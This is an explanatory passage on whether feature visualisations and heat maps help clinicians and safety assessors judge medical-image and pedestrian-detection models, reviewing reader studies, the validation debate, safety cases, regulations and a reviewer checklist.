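Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-image models (*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 2026). The studies covered 33 explanation methods, but not activation maximisation. Grad-CAM heat maps were the most common, used in 20 studies. The reviewers searched for studies up to November 2025 that mentioned surveys or questionnaires, so they could have missed a trial with a different design. The closest test of feature visualisation is Gustav and colleagues' study, in which four pathologists labelled synthetic tissue but did not use it to diagnose anyone.

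A feature visualisation is the same for every patient, which limits its use at the point of care. Suppose a classifier flags 50 X-rays for pneumonia and is wrong about 20 of them. A radiologist who sees the same "pneumonia" picture beside all 50 gets no help in finding those 20. The picture could also do harm, because a convincing image of hazy lungs might make the radiologist more willing to accept all 50 answers.

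### When clinicians see other explanations

The largest trial examined what happens when a model is systematically wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

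Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points on its own and by 9.1 points with explanations. The explanations recovered about 2 points, which could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would be less than two thirds of the accuracy lost with the biased model.

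The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations exposed the fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians saw these explanations and still did much worse than without AI. A feature visualisation that showed a shortcut would have the same limitation, because the viewer has to recognise the shortcut and decide to overrule the model.

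Some studies of ordinary models have been more encouraging. In the medical experiment of *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw explanations had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's answer. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain seems to have come from fewer false alarms. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, gave 76 dermatologists explanations that used dermatologists' own terms for moles and showed the relevant regions of the image. Balanced accuracy rose by 2.8 points, though 20 of the dermatologists did worse with the explanations and 34 did better.

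The dermatologists also saw each image first with the AI's answer alone and later with the explanation, so part of the gain could have come from seeing the image a second time. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* has the same weakness and far fewer readers. Its three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% with heat maps, but they had always first read the same scans without them.

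Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested an explanation that resembles dataset examples. Their model estimated a fetus's age by comparing parts of an ultrasound image with parts of images from its training data, and it showed those training images to the clinician. Ten clinicians each judged 65 images, first without help, then with the model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and the explanation. The estimate reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding the explanation reduced it to 14.3, but that difference could easily be chance, and some clinicians got worse. Neither the clinicians' age nor their experience predicted who would benefit.

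| Task | With the AI's answer alone | With an explanation too |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Lung lesions on X-rays | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Melanoma | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Brain tumour grading | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Age of a fetus (average error) | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

The figures use different measures, so they can be compared only within a row. The brain tumour results come from a study of 35 neurosurgeons in the review by Ud Din and colleagues. The neurosurgeons scored 82.5% without AI, so nearly all of the improvement came from the AI's answer. When the explanation led them to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

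That study also shows why the review's totals should be read with care. The reviewers report that explanations had a positive effect on decisions in 23 of 34 studies, but they count the neurosurgeon study among the 23, although the explanation itself added only 0.8 points. Ten or fewer clinicians took part in 33 of the review's 51 studies, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias.

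Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model's mistakes. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In the two studies where explanations helped, the researchers had designed the system to make clinicians think, for example by showing evidence both for and against a diagnosis. In one study, 45 physicians in a working emergency department received AI predictions and heat maps for chest X-rays but did not change their diagnoses.

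*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 doctors and medical students, and 88% agreed that an AI should explain its diagnosis. Yet half of the participants trusted false diagnoses, and they rated heat maps as harder to understand than no explanation. Demand for an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it will help.

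### The argument for validation instead

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam make the best-known case against relying on such explanations. They accept that explanations can be useful for understanding how a model behaves in general, but object to using them to justify a decision about one patient.

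A heat map does not show what the model detected in the highlighted area, so the doctor has to judge whether the area makes sense. People tend to assume that the model noticed what they would have noticed, so a plausible map can reassure the doctor even when the prediction is wrong. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should base their trust in a model on thorough validation, meaning tests of its accuracy on patients from the hospital that supplied the training data and from elsewhere.

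A recent experiment supports them on the central point. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two chest X-ray classifiers on data from one US hospital and tested them there, at another US hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how plausible each heat map was with the ratio

E = share of the heat map inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

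If the chest covers half of the image and contains 80% of the heat map, E is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image would give an E of 1.

The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen correct finding had a higher E than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless measure would score 50%. For the older type of network, E scored 48% at the training hospital and 62% in Hanoi. The classifier's confidence, measured by how far the logit was above the decision threshold, scored 65% and 69%.

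In Hanoi, 57% of this network's positive findings were false alarms. The share fell to 42% when the researchers kept only the half in which the network was most confident, but only to 50% when they kept the half with the most plausible heat maps. A radiologist might learn more from a heat map than this result suggests, because no clinicians took part and E measures only one kind of plausibility. But a feature visualisation could not lower the share of false alarms in such a test, because it is identical for right and wrong findings.

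Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply to Ghassemi and several other critics. They point out that the problem with explaining single decisions mostly concerns images. A pixel means nothing on its own, but a blood glucose value has a clinical meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it was a sensible reason for a prediction. This is a fair defence of explanations for health records, but they largely concede the critics' point about X-rays and tissue slides.

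They also note that doctors already weigh uncertain and conflicting evidence, such as a suspicious scan and a normal blood test, and could treat an explanation as one more piece of evidence. This works only if the explanation contains information about the patient. A feature visualisation contains none, though a heat map may contain a little.

Their most useful reply for feature visualisation is that hospitals can use explanation as well as validation. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and their results can be out of date by the time the model is in use. An explanation could help developers discard an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. However, Carloni's more accurate classifiers had the less readable pictures, so developers should not discard a model just because its pictures are unclear. If a picture looks odd, they should run a test before discarding the model.

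A recent paper, *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models*, argues the opposing view that trust should rest on validation and on studies of whether a model improves medical decisions. It warns that an explanation can lead doctors to trust a model too much, or to reject a good model because the explanation conflicts with what they know.

The second danger is that an explanation can keep a patient from benefiting from a correct prediction. A reader study in *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) contains an example. The AI correctly identified a lump as malignant, but seven of the eight readers thought its heat map highlighted the wrong region, and seven of the eight kept their original diagnosis of benign. This was one case, which the researchers had picked out as controversial, so it doesn't show how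 often this happens.

On present evidence, clinicians should not base any decision about a patient on a feature visualisation. They can use what engineers learn by investigating one. If a picture leads a team to discover that the word "PORTABLE" raises the pneumonia logit, the radiologists need a written warning to double-check positive results from mobile machines, but they don't need the picture.

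### What engineers can put in a safety case

Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploratory work, where an engineer looks for ideas about what a model might respond to. They advise against using it for confirmatory work, where the engineer tests whether one of those ideas is true.

The two need separate evidence, because anyone who looks at enough pictures will find something odd. Suppose an engineer notices 40 suspicious patterns in the visualisations of a pedestrian detector, and none of them affects how well it detects people. The engineer tests each pattern on recorded scenes, using a statistical test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

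1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

The engineer should therefore repeat any positive result on new scenes before reporting a fault.

The distinction matters most in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. One might be that, in daylight, a detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians who are away from marked crossings.

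A visualisation that shows a human outline and no stripes cannot support the claim that a detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians, because it does not measure how many the detector misses. Engineers can test the claim on real scenes. If the detector missed exactly one in 1,000, its chance of finding all of 3,000 pedestrians in unrelated scenes would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If it does find all 3,000, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below one in 1,000, at least for scenes like those in the test.

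Visualisations can go in the part of the safety case that records how the team searched for hazards. The invented entries below show how an engineer could word the results.

| What the pictures showed | What the team did | What the safety case can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes in the "pedestrian" picture | Edited the stripes out of 500 real scenes, and 60 detections disappeared | The detector partly relies on crossings, and the team must correct this or limit the detector's use |
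| Stripes in the "pedestrian" picture | Edited the stripes out of 500 real scenes, and no detections disappeared | The test found no reliance on crossings in scenes of this kind |
| Nothing unusual | No further test | The team looked for faults with this method and saw none |

People are most likely to overstate the last entry. In the experiments of Casper and colleagues, people missed most of the planted faults, so a team that sees nothing unusual cannot conclude that the detector uses no shortcuts. If the team has measured how often its reviewers find artificial markings, it should give that rate beside the entry.

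A visualisation can also disprove a claim in a safety case, such as the claim that only images with a human outline produce a high pedestrian logit. The engineer would then have to replace it with a narrower claim about the images the car's camera produces, and test that claim.

### What the rules ask for

Jabbour and colleagues ran their trial partly because recent regulatory guidance had called for explanations to reduce the harm from a model's errors. Their results, and the review by Ud Din and colleagues, give little support for the idea that adding any explanation makes a system safer. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, another systematic review, advises readers to treat explanations as supporting information and not as proof that a model is safe.

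| Text | What it asks for | Where a visualisation could fit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Enough transparency for users to interpret the output, instructions that describe accuracy and limits, and human oversight | Technical documentation of how the developer examined the model |
| US guiding principles on transparency (2024) and draft guidance on AI-enabled devices (2025) | Clear information about purpose, development, performance and, when available, the model's logic | Background on the model's logic |
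| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on AI in road vehicles | A safety argument with evidence from data, analysis and testing | The search for possible causes of error |
| UN Regulation No. 157 (2021) and the 2026 draft global rules on automated driving | Safety documentation, audits and tests, and in the draft rules a full safety case | Supporting material in the manufacturer's documentation |

A visualisation alone would not satisfy any of these texts.

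The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an explanation. It treats most diagnostic image software as high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess. Under Article 13, the people who use a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

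A visualisation of the "pneumonia" class does little to meet these requirements. If a classifier returns 91%, a radiologist needs to know how many patients with such a score turned out to have pneumonia, for example 60 in every 100. The supplier can put this in the instructions without explaining the network's units.

Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions. The right covers listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and a classifier is not covered merely because it is a medical device. Where the right applies, the person is entitled to learn what role the system played in the decision about them. A feature visualisation cannot show that, because it isn't about any particular person.

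The start dates for these duties have changed. The original Act set 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and 2 August 2026 for most other high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the first date to 2 August 2028 and the second to 2 December 2027. A separate proposal from December 2025 would regulate AI in medical devices mainly through the EU's medical device rules. Suppliers should therefore check the current text of the Act and the medical device rules before planning around a date.

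In their joint transparency principles, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators ask for information about a model's logic only when it is available, so a supplier can meet the principles without a feature visualisation. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA accepts that explanation tools can make a model more transparent, but warns that they can mislead users if the supplier has not designed and tested them for those users. By that standard, a supplier who wants to show feature visualisations to radiologists should first test them with radiologists.

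US law also exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. A supplier of an X-ray classifier therefore cannot avoid FDA review by adding an explanation.

Rules for autonomous driving put more weight on safety arguments and tests than on explanations. The EU AI Act leaves vehicles mostly to EU vehicle legislation. ISO/PAS 8800 is a voluntary specification that extends the car industry's existing safety standards to AI. Developers who follow it analyse how an AI component could fail and support their safety argument with evidence. A visualisation could help with the failure analysis.

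UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. It requires the car to record events such as when the system was switched on and when it prompted the driver to take over. Investigators can use these records to work out what happened before a crash, but not why a network failed to detect a pedestrian. The draft global rules, which a UN expert group approved in January 2026, cover automated driving more broadly. They would require the manufacturer to provide a safety case and to keep monitoring the vehicles on the road.

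Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a model can change its visualisations while keeping its accuracy, so a regulator or auditor who receives visualisations in a submission should not rely on them alone.

### A checklist for a submitted visualisation

The checklist below is for hospital buyers, safety assessors, regulators and anyone else who has to judge a visualisation they did not make.

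| Check | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who made the pictures and from which version of the model, and whether the reviewer can make new ones | The pictures come from an earlier version, or only the supplier can make them |
| Settings | The unit, regulariser, transformations and other choices, in enough detail to repeat the work | Nobody can say what the regulariser removes |
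| Repeat runs | Every picture from at least ten random starts | The supplier shows only the clearest picture |
| Dataset examples | Real images that activate the unit strongly and moderately, with all activation values | The real images share a cue that the synthetic pictures lack |
| Sanity check | A layer-by-layer comparison with real images | The activations resemble those of other classes just as much |
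| Test on real images | The effect of adding and removing the supposed cue, with control edits | The supplier has no such test, or the cue changes few decisions |

The last check matters most. The other five help the reviewer decide whether a visualisation is worth following up, but one that passes all five still only suggests what the model responds to.

Suppose a supplier submits a picture of hazy lungs as evidence that its classifier recognises pneumonia by haze. The reviewer has the complete settings and can run the program that generated the picture on the current version of the model. All ten runs show haze, and the pictures pass the sanity check. But 14 of the 20 X-rays with the highest logits also contain the word "PORTABLE", which appears in none of the synthetic pictures.

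The reviewer therefore asks for a test on 200 other X-rays that contain the word and that the classifier labelled as pneumonia. Covering the word with matching background changes 90 of the 200 labels to "no pneumonia". Covering an area of the same size in the opposite corner changes two. The reviewer should reject the supplier's claim, even though the picture is clear and repeatable and the classifier does respond to haze.
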